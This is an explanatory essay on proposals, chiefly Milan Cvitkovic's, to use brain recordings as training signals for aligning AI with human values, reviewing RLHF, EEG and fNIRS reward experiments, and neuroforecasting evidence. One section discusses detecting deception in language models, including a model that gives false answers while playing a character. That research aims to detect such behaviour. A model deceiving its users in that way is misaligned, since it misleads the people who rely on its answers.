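# Milan Cvitkovic's proposal to use brain data to specify human values for AI systems

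## What Cvitkovic proposes and the problem it addresses

Milan Cvitkovic, a neurotechnology founder, has proposed that recordings of brain activity could help teach AI systems what people value. He holds that a person's brain contains more information about their moral judgments and wellbeing than their words, votes or ratings convey, and that devices that can read some of it would give AI developers more and better training data. The proposal addresses AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values.

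Cvitkovic worked in machine learning before he turned to neurotechnology. SXSW's *Milan Cvitkovic*, a speaker biography from March 2022, lists a Caltech doctorate in computing and mathematical sciences and research jobs at Amazon Web Services and at PostEra, a medicinal chemistry startup. He was then strategy lead at Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches research organizations built around a single project. He later founded Integral Neurotechnologies. Integral's *Pitch Us a Job*, a recruitment notice, lists him as chief executive and describes the company's first device, an implanted deep-brain interface for severely affected patients. The device is a medical product, but it also records brain activity, and recording implants are among the tools he has in mind for alignment.

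Cvitkovic set out the idea in 2022 in *Cause Area*, a long report on neurotechnology, which he defines as any tool that directly observes or changes the state of a nervous system. This definition includes antidepressants, but the alignment proposal mostly needs tools that observe. The report is partly a pitch to donors. It recommends funding organizations of the type Convergent launches, among other things, and a shorter version was entered in a competition run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He repeated the case in a talk in Lisbon the same year, available as Protocol Labs' *The Transformative Power of Neurotechnology*, and in a 2023 essay, "Neurotechnology is Critical for AI Alignment". Robert Long's *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021) had already described brain data as a possible "alignment aid", and *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment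 Workshop January 2023* summarizes a meeting on the subject.

### How developers collect human judgments

The usual way to train a language model on what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a model that can already write, give it a prompt, and ask a person which of two of its answers is better. They repeat this many thousands of times, with many people.

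Next they fit a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The fitting relies on an assumed link between scores and choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives A a 50% chance of winning; if A leads by two points, it gives A about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. A reward model fitted this way can rank two answers, but it has no fixed score above which an answer is acceptable.

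In the last step, the developers train the original model against those scores. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much. Nobody reads most of the answers written at this stage. The final model has little chance of learning anything at this stage that the reward model failed to learn from the comparisons.

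A single comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, and a hundred thousand comparisons carry at most 12.5 kilobytes. A comparison carries less when its outcome is predictable, as in the 88% case above, where the person's choice carries about half a bit on average. The choice also doesn't show how strongly the person felt, since someone who slightly prefers A and someone appalled by B give the same answer.

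The one-bit limit should not be overstated, because it comes from the format. Developers can also ask for ratings on a scale or for written criticism, and a paragraph of criticism holds far more than one bit. The harder limit is that all of these methods record only what a person can and will express in words or choices. If a reader finds an answer vaguely manipulative but cannot say why, or holds an opinion they would be embarrassed to admit, that reaction or opinion may never reach the reward model. A case for brain data has to rest mainly on this second limit.

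### The argument of the 2022 report

In *Cause Area*, Cvitkovic starts from the problem that even if humanity has values for an AI system to learn, it isn't clear what evidence the system should infer them from. He suggests that neurotechnology might supply data on moral judgments and on subjective wellbeing.

People usually express moral judgments by speaking or voting. Cvitkovic wants neuroimaging that can detect a moral intuition, a judgment or moral uncertainty without the person expressing anything. This data could be collected passively. Suppose someone spends the day wearing a neuroimaging device and smart glasses that film their surroundings, and sees a stranger push an old man out of a queue. The glasses record the scene and the device records the wearer's disapproval, which together make one training example. The wearer produces it without any effort and can produce another a minute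 later.

In the Lisbon talk, Cvitkovic emphasizes the value of context. He says that talking about a hypothetical case is different from watching a judgment form in a real situation. He also expects a recording of someone deliberating over a hard moral question to show more of the process than the person could convey by thinking aloud.

Some of this gain does not require brain data. Glasses that filmed the scene and prompted the wearer with questions would also capture judgments in context, and asking for a confidence rating would capture some of the uncertainty. A brain recording would add the moments when nobody asks, and the reactions that a wearer would misreport or fail to notice. That could still be a large gain, but the proposal's advantage would then depend on cases where there is no report from the wearer to check the recording against.

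Cvitkovic's claim about quality goes further than his claim about quantity. He writes that neuroimaging could separate moral judgments from other processes that get mixed up with them, such as motivated reasoning, in which a person builds a justification for a conclusion they already wanted, and memory reconsolidation, in which a memory becomes open to change when someone recalls it. For example, a manager who has just fired a friend may sincerely explain why it was fair, but both processes could have shaped that explanation. A brain recording made at the moment of decision might show something different. Cvitkovic gives this idea one sentence in the report and describes no procedure for it. Better equipment would not solve the problem that people also revise their first reactions for good reasons. To remove only the motivated part of someone's thinking, an experimenter needs some prior view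 of which revisions are improvements.

Cvitkovic told his Lisbon audience that the intuition behind the proposal is that, whatever one's philosophy of ethics, the brain is "empirically the ultimate arbiter of morality", and anyone who disagrees is using a brain to do so. He added that a few thousand years of introspection and language have not produced a statement of human morality that looks suitable for aligning AI, so it seems prudent to try something else. That is a reasonable case for exploring other approaches. His argument about the brain proves less than it appears to, because the brain produces considered statements of principle as well as flashes of disapproval, and their shared origin gives no reason to trust the flash over the statement.

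The other kind of data measures wellbeing. Many moral systems make raising wellbeing a primary goal, but people are poor at remembering how they felt and predicting how they will feel. They also often fail to act in ways that would make them better off, which is a reason to distrust their behavior as evidence. Cvitkovic gives the example of depression. People in general estimate that moderate depression is two to four times as bad as living with a limp, while people who have had both depression and mobility problems rate the depression as about ten times worse for their wellbeing. An AI system that learned from the general estimate would badly undervalue treating depression. Cvitkovic argues that a direct measure of wellbeing in the brain could correct such errors and become part of the objective that an AI system optimizes.

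It is a good example of people predicting badly, but a weaker example of the need for brain data, because the correction came from asking people with the relevant experience. Cvitkovic acknowledges elsewhere in the report that measuring wellbeing is an open problem. A scale from 0 to 10, for instance, implies that wellbeing has an upper limit. In Lisbon he said that researchers would have to work out what wellbeing is at the neurological level before they could measure it. Wellbeing can also conflict with people's values. Plenty of people knowingly take on a project or a duty that makes them less happy, and they would object to an assistant that steered them out of it.

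### Whose values, and a parliament of models

Cvitkovic begins the report's discussion of values data by admitting that alignment may not be a well-posed task, because "human values" may not be a well-defined concept. Cvitkovic later adds that it may be impossible to derive human values from any single person's brain. They could be a property of many minds together, and might even contradict what some individuals value. This is a serious concession for a proposal about data, because more measurements won't make human values definite if they aren't already.

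Cvitkovic's partial solution is to train models that each reproduce a particular person's value judgments. Brain data could help train these models, which he likens to partial emulations of each person's brain. With enough of them, an advanced AI system could consult them as a "moral parliament". Real people would presumably be too slow, since the system might need to consult them every second.

He attaches a condition: it is conceivable, he writes, that such models would predict each person's judgments with much less error than the variance in judgments between people. One way to write this down is to let j be a person's true judgment of some case, on a numerical scale, and ĵ the model's prediction. The condition is then

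average of (ĵ − j)² across people < variance of j across people

The right-hand side is the error from predicting the average judgment for everyone. If half of a population rates an act 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8, predicting the average of 5 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 9. Individual models that are typically off by one point have an error of 1, so they preserve the disagreement. Models that fail the condition are no better than a single model of the average person, so a parliament of them would not represent the population's disagreements.

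Meeting the condition would give the parliament accurate members, but it would not settle who gets a seat, how votes are counted, or what happens when a majority holds a cruel view. The report proposes no rules for these matters. The scheme also does not strictly require neurotechnology. Developers could train individual models on interviews and past choices, and brain recordings would be worth using only if they lowered the left-hand side further than those cheaper sources do.

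### How soon, and with what tools

Cvitkovic estimates that, with concerted effort, neurotechnologies then in clinical or preclinical development could advance enough to meaningfully benefit AI safety in 10 to 20 years (2032 to 2042, counting from 2022). In a talk published by Protocol Labs, he said that none of his AI-related ideas was likely to matter within five years and called neurotechnology "not a silver bullet by any means". He presents it as an addition to other approaches, and did not want anyone to cut back existing work on language model safety, interpretability or governance for its sake. It has the advantage of drawing mainly on neurobiologists and biomedical engineers, whom AI safety research mostly isn't competing to hire.

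His estimate is shorter than the one he gives for neurotechnology's effects on society at large, which averages 30 years, because he thinks alignment needs only a few users. His example is an AI system that learns by imitating a single person's values. If the early stages of powerful AI are sensitive to starting conditions, better access to that person's moral judgments could matter a lot, even if no one else ever buys the device. This reduces the dependence on mass adoption, but it is hard to reconcile with the parliament, which needs many people, and with the suggestion that human values may not be found in any one brain.

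Cvitkovic does not expect much from current tools. When a reader of *Cause Area* commented that EEG (electrodes on the scalp) and fMRI (a scanner that tracks blood oxygen) had produced little relevant to such risks, he agreed that they were likely not the methods to prioritize, except as aids to other technology. He was relying on future tools, and the report singles out ultrasound imaging, with prototypes that improve on fMRI's resolution and sensitivity tenfold.

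The report also suggests a milestone for forecasters, the date when a neuroimaging system can predict a user's answers to yes-or-no moral questions with more than 90% accuracy. The milestone is usefully concrete, but the threshold needs a baseline. On questions where 19 people in 20 agree, a program without any brain data can score 95% by always giving the majority answer, so the test would be more informative if it used questions that divide people.

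### The 2023 essay and the argument about deception

The stored forum copy of "Neurotechnology is Critical for AI Alignment" contains only readers' comments, so this account relies on the responses of one reader, Joseph Emerson. His comment shows that Cvitkovic organized the essay into numbered propositions, each supported by reasons. The second reason for the first proposition concerns human mental operations such as deception. To find out whether an AI model performs one of these operations, researchers must first define it, and the best way to check the definition is to test it in humans.

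Emerson developed the thought in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in the Human Brain Part 1*, which credits Cvitkovic with many of its ideas. Lying involves saying something one believes to be false, so a lie detector for AI has to identify what the AI believes. Researchers had already trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, using pairs of statements and their negations, and found that it could track which statements were true even when the model's output was wrong. It was unclear whether the classifier had found anything that should be called a belief. Emerson proposed running the same method on fMRI data from people, who can tell the experimenter what they believe and can lie on request. If the method failed on people, or if they could hide their beliefs from it by thinking of something else, that would be a reason against relying on it in machines.

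In the comment to Cvitkovic, Emerson was less sure that the human comparison is necessary. One can define deception by its effects, as systematically producing false beliefs in others for some end besides the truth, and then look for what causes it inside the model. A language model might give false answers because it is playing a character that gives false answers, with no belief or intention involved. A definition checked against human lying would miss that case, even though the user would still be misled. Emerson left the question open, but this objection seems strong for anyone who only wants to prevent the behavior.

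None of this bears directly on values. In the deception argument, researchers use the human brain to test whether an instrument for reading minds works before they use it on a machine, while in the values argument the brain is the source of what the machine should learn. Researchers could validate an excellent lie detector on human volunteers and still not know how to read a moral judgment from a brain scan, or whether to follow it. The other AI-related ideas in the 2022 report, such as copying the brain's learning algorithms or using lie detection to enforce agreements between AI companies, are also separate from the values argument.

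### What the argument about values assumes

For brain data to improve on what people say and choose, four things have to be true:

- The signal can be recorded. Some device must pick up the relevant activity in daily life, over long periods, from people willing to wear it or have it implanted.
- It can be decoded. A decoder, the model that turns recorded activity into an estimate of a mental state, must tell disapproval of an act apart from surprise, boredom or a headache, including in situations that its makers never tested.
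- It reveals values. The decoded state has to be evidence of what the person cares about, and better evidence in at least some cases than the person's own considered answer.
- It survives optimization. Once developers train a capable AI system to score well on the signal, a high score must still mean that people are getting what they value. Cvitkovic himself warns that this could go wrong.

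## How a brain recording would become a training signal

Training an AI system on brain activity takes four steps. A person watches the system do something, such as answer a question or move a robot arm. A device records the person's brain activity while they watch. A decoder estimates their reaction from the recording, for example as a probability p that they noticed a mistake. The training software then converts p into a score and adds it to the system's reward, so the system becomes less likely to behave in ways that people react badly to.

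Language model developers could also use the decoded reactions one stage earlier, to fit the reward model. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, calls the general approach "reinforcement learning from human brain" and suggests adding EEG to the rating sessions that developers already run. The paper is theoretical, and experiments with the approach so far have mostly involved simple games and simulated robots.

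### What a recording could add to a rating

Robert Long's 2021 post describes possible gains in both the quantity and quality of information. A recording of a person's brain activity as they write adds information that their sentences alone don't carry. A model trained on both might also learn to think about a sentence the way a person does, while a model trained only on text might produce the same sentence using concepts that no human has.

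In some alignment schemes, a model learns from a person's yes-or-no approval of its answers, or of the arguments that two models make in a debate. Long's most concrete suggestion is that a brain signal might show how the person felt about an answer as well as whether they approved. One reader of the post imagined the signal giving several scores for the same answer, such as 4 out of 10 for approval, 7 for funniness and 1 for grossness, because few people could report on 15 such scales at once.

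Long was not sure that any of this would work better than asking people for a rating from 1 to 10. He also listed signals that are cheaper to measure, including facial expression, pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance. A fair test would have to compare brain data with these signals, because a camera that records someone wincing may supply much of the same information.

### Experiments with the brain's response to mistakes

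Most experiments use the error-related potential, a brief change in the EEG that occurs when a person notices a mistake, including one made by a machine. The response is involuntary, so the person only has to watch the machine.

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded EEG from five people as they watched a program play three grid games. In one game, the program took a step through a maze every 1.5 seconds. Decoders trained on the recordings scored between 0.77 and 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A decoder trained on a game about catching eggs scored 0.81 on the maze without retraining.

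Nobody could comfortably watch every step of a training run, so each person watched 10 or 20 complete maze games beforehand. The researchers fitted a reward function to those reactions and trained the program on

r = r_env + β × r_brain, where β = 3e^(−k/80)

Here r_env is the game's own reward, r_brain is the reward learned from the reactions, and k is the number of games played so far. The weight β starts at 3, drops to about 1.1 after 80 games and is close to zero after 400. The brain signal therefore helps most early, when the program has learned little, and decoding errors do less damage later. The program learned 2.25 times as fast as without brain data. It also needed 76% fewer recorded reactions than a version that used a reaction at every step.

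Xu and colleagues also tested whether people could do the same job with buttons. Online workers labeled moves in a maze at the same pace, and the researchers excluded those who had labeled fewer than half of the moves. The rest correctly labeled 74% of the good moves but only 53% of the bad ones. In an analysis of twelve people's EEG, the decoders correctly labeled 70% of good moves and 73% of bad ones. The comparison is imperfect because the button group were anonymous online workers and the EEG group were laboratory volunteers, but it does suggest that brain signals have an advantage when people must judge quickly. That advantage matters less for judging a chatbot's answers, because readers can take as long as they like.

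Two experiments from 2025 used a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to move an object past obstacles. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used existing EEG recordings of twelve people who had watched a real robot make errors. Most of their decoders were 70% to 90% accurate. The brain reward was 1 − p, and they combined it with the task's own reward, trying weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. They repeated each run with five random seeds and compared the results with those from a "sparse" reward, which covered only success and collisions, and a "dense" reward, which also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signal, compared with 0% with the sparse reward and 54% with the dense one.

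Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used a slightly different formula:

r_total = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

With the weight α at 0.3, a movement loses 0.12 points if the decoder is 90% sure that it looked like an error, and gains 0.12 if the decoder is 90% sure that it didn't. At p = 0.5 the reward stays the same. Again with five seeds per person, the arm succeeded 37% of the time at this weight, compared with 22% for the sparse reward alone. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 45 and 38 percentage points, respectively. Success fell to 26% at a weight of 0.4 and to 14% at 0.5, which is lower than the 22% without brain data. The arm also had the fewest collisions at 0.5, and Kim and colleagues think the stronger signal had made it too cautious.

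These two experiments differ in their reward formulas, training lengths and baseline results, but both use recordings from the same twelve people, so the second adds no evidence from new people. Kim's 2025 master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, repeats the results of the first experiment.

A bigger problem with both experiments is that nobody watched the simulated arm. The researchers played back old recordings in step with the simulation, and the papers don't give the rule that matched movements to recordings. If the software chose an "error" recording whenever the simulator counted a movement as bad, the judgment came from the simulator and the brain data only added noise. The experiments would then show that an agent can learn from a noisy reward, but not that it can learn from a person watching it. The 2020 maze experiment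 is better evidence on this point because people watched the games they were judging.

Other groups have tried fNIRS, which shines near-infrared light through the forehead to track blood oxygen. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot and two video games. Its decoders averaged 67% when telling good performance from bad, and 46% with three grades of performance, on a score that penalizes both misses and false alarms. A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used data from 21 people to train a simulated robot. Adding the signal to the reward made little or no difference. The robot learned better when the signal adjusted its estimate of how much reward each action would bring in the long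 run, so where a brain signal enters training can matter a lot.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to rating a chatbot. Ten people looked at AI-generated images and marked each as satisfying or not, and the best decoder predicted their answers from EEG with 81% accuracy. The system used these predictions to decide whether to revise an image, not to train the image model. The researchers also discarded every image that a participant rated differently on a second look. This made the data cleaner but removed the cases where people were unsure, in which a brain recording might have added information that a button press doesn't capture.

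### From "that was a mistake" to a value

An error-related potential means roughly "that was a mistake", and whether something is a mistake depends on the goal. In the maze, everyone knew that the program should reach the target. Someone watching a robot pick a pocket might show an error response when the robot fumbles the wallet and none when it succeeds, even if they strongly disapprove of theft. The signal can help a system do a known task better, but it provides little information about which tasks are worth doing or what to give up for them.

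The fNIRS work is further from values because its labels record how close an action came to those of a near-optimal program. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may not have judged the actions that way. Satisfaction with an image is closer to a preference, but still far from a view about fairness or how to live.

### How much information survives the noise

The experiments make it possible to estimate what a noisy reaction is worth. Suppose that half of a system's outputs are good and half are bad, and that a decoder is right with probability q in both cases. Each decoded reaction then carries

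I = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits about whether the output was good. A perfect decoder gives 1 bit and guessing gives 0. At 70% accuracy the result is only 0.12 bits, so across many outputs it takes about eight reactions to supply as much information as one perfect label. At 80% a reaction carries 0.28 bits, and at 90% it carries 0.53.

In Long's post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asks how much meaningful data a person produces in 30 minutes with a recording device, compared with just typing. Someone typing 40 words a minute writes about 7,000 characters, or around 7,000 bits at a common estimate of one bit per character of English. A 64-electrode EEG cap that takes 1,000 readings a second, at 16 bits each, produces 1.8 billion bits, almost all of which are irrelevant to what the person thinks of the output. If the person reacts to a new action every 1.5 seconds and a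 decoder reads those reactions with 70% accuracy, half an hour yields about 140 bits of judgment. A person who accurately pressed a button every ten seconds would supply 180 bits.

Not all typed text is about values either, and a decoder that could read more than yes or no would do better. Still, for simple judgments, brain recordings don't yet provide more data than typed text, as Long hoped they would. They would if people wore the devices all day, as Cvitkovic imagines.

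Repetition can also make up for noise. If nine people react to the same output, and each reaction is decoded with 70% accuracy and independent errors, the majority vote is right 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning does some of this averaging already. With a 70% decoder, a good action earns a positive score 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, so the good action still scores higher on average over many trials. This helps explain why mediocre decoders were enough in the robot experiments. EEG can also be used to read which movement a person intends. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) reports 70% accuracy on this task offline and 86% in live use, where the system combined overlapping stretches of recording and let users cancel a wrong reading by looking away.

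Averaging does not remove systematic error. If a decoder mistakes surprise for disapproval, averaging the readings from nine surprised people will still indicate disapproval, and a system trained on the result will learn to avoid surprising people. The maze data show a milder bias, since the decoders caught 77% of errors in which the program moved to a wrong square but 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed put. A program trained on that signal would get a slightly weaker penalty for wrongly staying put, however many people watched.

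### Which device could do the recording

The spatial figures below come mostly from *Cause Area*.

| Method | Finest detail | Speed | Coverage | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Centimeters | Milliseconds | Mostly the brain's outer surface | No |
| fNIRS | Centimeters | Blood response lags by 5 to 7 seconds | Surface under the headset | No |
| fMRI | About 1 mm | About 1 second | Whole brain | No, but the person must lie in a scanner |
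| Functional ultrasound | Millimeters or finer | Fast pulses, slower blood response | Region under the probe | Not always, but the skull blurs the image |
| Electrodes on the cortex | Millimeters | Milliseconds | The area they cover | Yes |
| Electrodes in the cortex | Single neurons | Under a millisecond | A few millimeters around the implant | Yes |

No device in the table offers both fine detail and wide coverage. EEG and fNIRS, which a healthy person could wear all day, are among the least detailed and are weakest in the deep regions, such as the amygdala, that take part in emotional reactions. Implants can pick out single neurons, but surgeons usually place them in the motor cortex to help paralyzed people control a cursor or a robotic hand, and the motor cortex isn't an obvious place to look for moral judgments. Implants also damage the brain. By one estimate, the widely used Utah array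 destroys about 200 neurons for each one it records.

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has been growing exponentially, though slowly. If it doubles every T years, getting from N₀ neurons to N takes T × log₂(N/N₀) years. A commenter on the January 2023 workshop assumed a doubling time of 7.4 years and an optimistic start of 10,000 neurons, and concluded that recordings would reach all 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain by 2104. But those figures give 172 years, or about 2195. Reaching that number by 2104 would require the count to double every three and a half years.

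*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives a newer estimate of 5.2 years for the doubling time with electrodes, which shortens the wait to about 121 years. The number of neurons recorded with optical imaging doubles every 1.6 years, but this method relies on making neurons glow when they fire, which researchers do mostly in animals.

A values decoder would not need to record every neuron. A few dozen electrodes on the scalp are enough to detect that someone saw a mistake. Nobody knows how many neurons it would take to read a moral judgment, or where those neurons are, so we can't use the growth curve to predict when Cvitkovic's proposal would become feasible.

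### Whether the tools would arrive in time

At the two-hour workshop, 16 researchers and specialists ranked ways of using neurotechnology for alignment, including brain-based reward signals. They judged that the approaches with the greatest potential benefit were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop. The exercise was brief, participants chose their own groups, and each group ranked only one factor, so the results are little more than informed opinion. They are consistent with the table, where the best signals require the hardest engineering.

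Cvitkovic based his estimate of 10 to 20 years on earlier devices, which he found tend to take that long to get from preclinical development to a successful demonstration in people. Some took longer. Researchers conceived of cortical electrode arrays in 1980 and a patient first used one to control an artificial hand in 2004, but no commercial version had US approval by 2022. The estimate also covers only the time to a successful demonstration, which shows only that a device can record. Researchers would still have to build a decoder for moral judgments and check it before anyone trained an AI system on the results.

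Cvitkovic published the estimate the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI companies now release leading models every few months, while a new implant can spend years in trials. If developers need better data on values before 2032, they will probably have to get it from devices that already exist.

AI could speed up part of the work. On the same recordings, Zhang and colleagues got 70% accuracy from a small network trained from scratch and 81% from one first trained on large collections of EEG. By the formula above, that more than doubles the information in each reaction. But software can't recover activity that the electrodes didn't pick up, or shorten the years of follow-up needed to show that an implant is safe.

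## Whether brain activity reveals what people value

Even a perfect recording device would be useful for alignment only if brain activity is better evidence of people's values than what they say and do. Researchers have tested parts of that claim, mostly by trying to predict what people will choose, watch or pay for.

### The argument that actions are only part of the picture

Donoso makes the most general case for brain data. He writes B(t) for a person's brain activity over time, A(t) for their observable actions, and B*(t) for the neuroimaging data available on that person. All voluntary actions start in the brain, so he treats A as a subset or projection of B. Developers who train a model on text and ratings have only A. Brain recordings, B*, could also capture a person's confidence, effort, and the alternatives they considered and dropped.

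Information theory supports part of this. If V is a person's values, and their brain activity fixes their actions, then

I(V; B) ≥ I(V; A)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. But developers would have B*, not B, and no such inequality holds for B*. A blurry scan can easily contain less about someone's values than one honest sentence. That B* adds something to A is only a hypothesis, and Donoso has not tested it. He is affiliated with Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a Lausanne company that would presumably benefit if AI developers took up the idea.

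Cvitkovic sensibly follows earlier work in holding that brain data is worth using when it costs less than behavioral data or provides information that behavior can't. Recordings currently cost more, so his argument depends on the second condition.

### Predicting what one person will choose

Cvitkovic wants to record people passively, so it matters whether brain activity reveals preferences when people aren't making decisions. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues tested this in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2014). They recorded how people's brains responded to options when those people weren't choosing between them, and fitted models that linked the responses to choices. The models predicted choices about new items and by new groups of people accurately enough to show that the approach was feasible. Alignment would require more than this, because a developer could usually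 just ask people what they would choose.

Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, compared brain data with people's own answers. Thirty people viewed 36 documentary projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in an fMRI scanner. For each project, they saw a picture for two seconds and a description for six, then had four seconds to decide whether to fund it. Each person had $5 to spend, and the researchers carried out one of that person's decisions, picked at random.

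After the scan, the participants rated how much they liked each project, how likely they thought it was to succeed, and how it had made them feel. A model that used these ratings predicted individual funding choices with 86.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A model that used activity in selected brain regions reached 57.8%. Combining the two gave 85.7%, so adding the brain data did not improve the predictions. The comparison somewhat favors the ratings, because people gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to fit their choices, but the gap is very large.

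*The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression* describes a similar result for a more personal decision. People saw faces in a scanner and later chose among partners at a speed-dating event. Their self-reported impressions predicted their choices, but activity in two brain regions associated with value did not, whether the researchers used it alone or alongside the reports.

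### Forecasting what crowds will do

The brain data did better at forecasting which of the 36 projects would later reach their funding goals on Kickstarter. Genevsky and colleagues found that the participants' ratings and choices predicted this with 52.9% accuracy, which was not significantly better than chance. Activity in the selected brain regions gave 59.1%, and a model using the whole brain gave 67%. Most of the predictive signal came from the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that responds when people anticipate a reward.

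The gap between 52.9% and 59.1% is about two projects out of 36. The type of picture also helped predict success, and seeing it takes no brain scan. Projects with a face in the picture met their goal 83% of the time, compared with 50% for text and 17% for places, and the three types were equally common. Someone who bet on the faces, bet against the places and flipped a coin for the rest would have been right about 72% of the time, which is higher than the 67% figure. However, that rule was made with the results already known, and the accumbens signal still helped after the researchers controlled for picture type.

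The same team repeated the study with 32 people and another 36 projects, and predicted the projects' outcomes with 61.1% accuracy from brain activity and 55.8% from behavior. Since 22 of the projects failed, a forecaster who always predicted failure would also have scored 61.1%. The researchers compared their result with a 50% baseline, which would be fair only if they had balanced successes and failures among the test projects, and they describe doing so only for the individual choices.

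A more recent follow-up provides stronger evidence. In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) recruited 2,956 people online to choose among crowdfunding projects and 992 to choose among videos. They then used laboratory participants' brain activity and choices to forecast the online choices. Activity in two brain regions explained 25% of the variation in support between crowdfunding projects, while the laboratory participants' own choices explained 10%. For videos, brain activity explained 22% and choices explained 0.5%. The laboratory participants' choices forecast those of online groups better when the groups resembled them in characteristics such as age and income, while accumbens activity forecast the choices of similar and dissimilar groups about equally well. The brain scans came from earlier studies, so only the online choices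 were new.

Genevsky and colleagues explain the result by splitting the value that person i places on option o into two parts:

U(i, o) = V_shared(o) + V_individual(i, o)

They think the accumbens mostly reflects an early emotional reaction that people share. Slower processes in the prefrontal cortex then bring in memories, context and personal considerations, which matter for that person's decision but add noise to a market forecast. The scans fit this account, since accumbens activity was more similar between people than prefrontal activity.

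This is the best evidence that a brain signal can contain information that choices leave out. But the signal measures the wrong part of U for most alignment purposes. If someone feels drawn to a film but declines to fund it because they would rather give the money to their sister, that reason is a value, and it belongs to the individual part of U. A signal that leaves out such reasons would be useful to a film distributor but a poor basis for the "moral parliament" in the 2022 report, which depends on preserving the differences between people.

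### Training language models on moral judgments

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) studied moral judgments rather than film preferences. They used fMRI recordings from an older experiment in which people read short scenarios, including accidental and intentional wrongs, and rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 1 to 4. They trained four language models to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions from a scenario's text, to answer questions from a benchmark of everyday moral judgments, or both.

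The brain data produced no consistent gain. RoBERTa-large averaged 80.6% on the benchmark with brain data and 79.0% without it, but DeBERTa, the largest model, averaged 52.9% with it and 64.1% without. Scores varied too much between training runs for either difference to be strong evidence of an effect. The researchers also checked whether training made the models' internal activity better at predicting the brain scans. For DeBERTa, the correlation rose from 0.271 to 0.273.

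This is weak evidence against the idea. The models were small even for 2024, with at most 864 million parameters, and fMRI blurs together several seconds of thought. The benchmark also grades answers against people's stated judgments, so if brain data did reveal something truer than what people say, a model that learned it would lose points.

### What a decoded signal means

Most decoders learn from labels that people supply. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on participants' button presses. They showed that the decoder wasn't simply detecting finger movement, because its accuracy peaked one to two seconds before the press and electrodes over the motor areas contributed little. Even so, its accuracy only measures how well its output matches the button presses.

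This matters when the labels are wrong. Suppose that a person's report equals their true value v plus an error e. A decoder trained to predict reports from brain activity B will approach

E[report | B] = E[v | B] + E[e | B]

where E means the average. If the errors are random, the second term is zero and the decoder can be more accurate than any single report. But some errors have a pattern in the brain. People may overrate answers that flatter them, and if feeling flattered has its own brain response, the decoder will learn to count that response as satisfaction.

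A possible solution is to train the decoder in settings where people have no reason to mislead others or themselves, then use it in settings where they have one. For example, researchers could train it on a volunteer's anonymous ratings of strangers' behavior, then use it to detect the volunteer's reaction to their own employer. This assumes that disapproval looks the same in the brain in both settings. The researchers could not check that assumption against what the volunteer says about the employer, because they distrust those reports.

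Developers could try to avoid labels by relying on what neuroscientists know about each brain region. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack warned in 2006 about the weakness of such "reverse inference", which means inferring a particular mental process from activity in a region. For example, Donoso's own survey links one region, the ventral striatum (which includes the accumbens), to expected reward, effort, novelty-seeking and confirming a new rule while solving a puzzle.

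Bayes' rule shows how much this matters outside the laboratory. Suppose that a region is active in 80% of the moments when a person disapproves of something and in 20% of other moments. In an experiment where half the scenes are objectionable, activity means disapproval 80% of the time. If the person disapproves of something in only 5% of moments in daily life, the result is

0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

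so about five signals in six would be false alarms. This would be a serious problem for Cvitkovic's plan to have people wear a recording device all day.

Donoso acknowledges that reverse inference is "not straightforward", but he considers it valid when researchers measure how well it predicts. He suggests recording several regions at once so that a model can separate value from novelty, effort and so on. Footage from smart glasses would also help, since a scene of someone pushing an old man makes disapproval more likely even before the brain data is considered. These are good replies, but researchers would again have to train a decoder on labeled examples.

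Even for simple preferences, the brain regions involved can depend on how researchers measure the preference. In *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, people chose between bundles of two milkshakes, and activity in the ventral striatum, midbrain and orbitofrontal cortex rose with how much they preferred a bundle. When people bid money for the bundles instead, their bids correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and dorsal striatum. People's choices and bids showed consistent preferences, but a decoder built on one set of regions could miss the preference in the other task.

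### Telling preferences from mistakes

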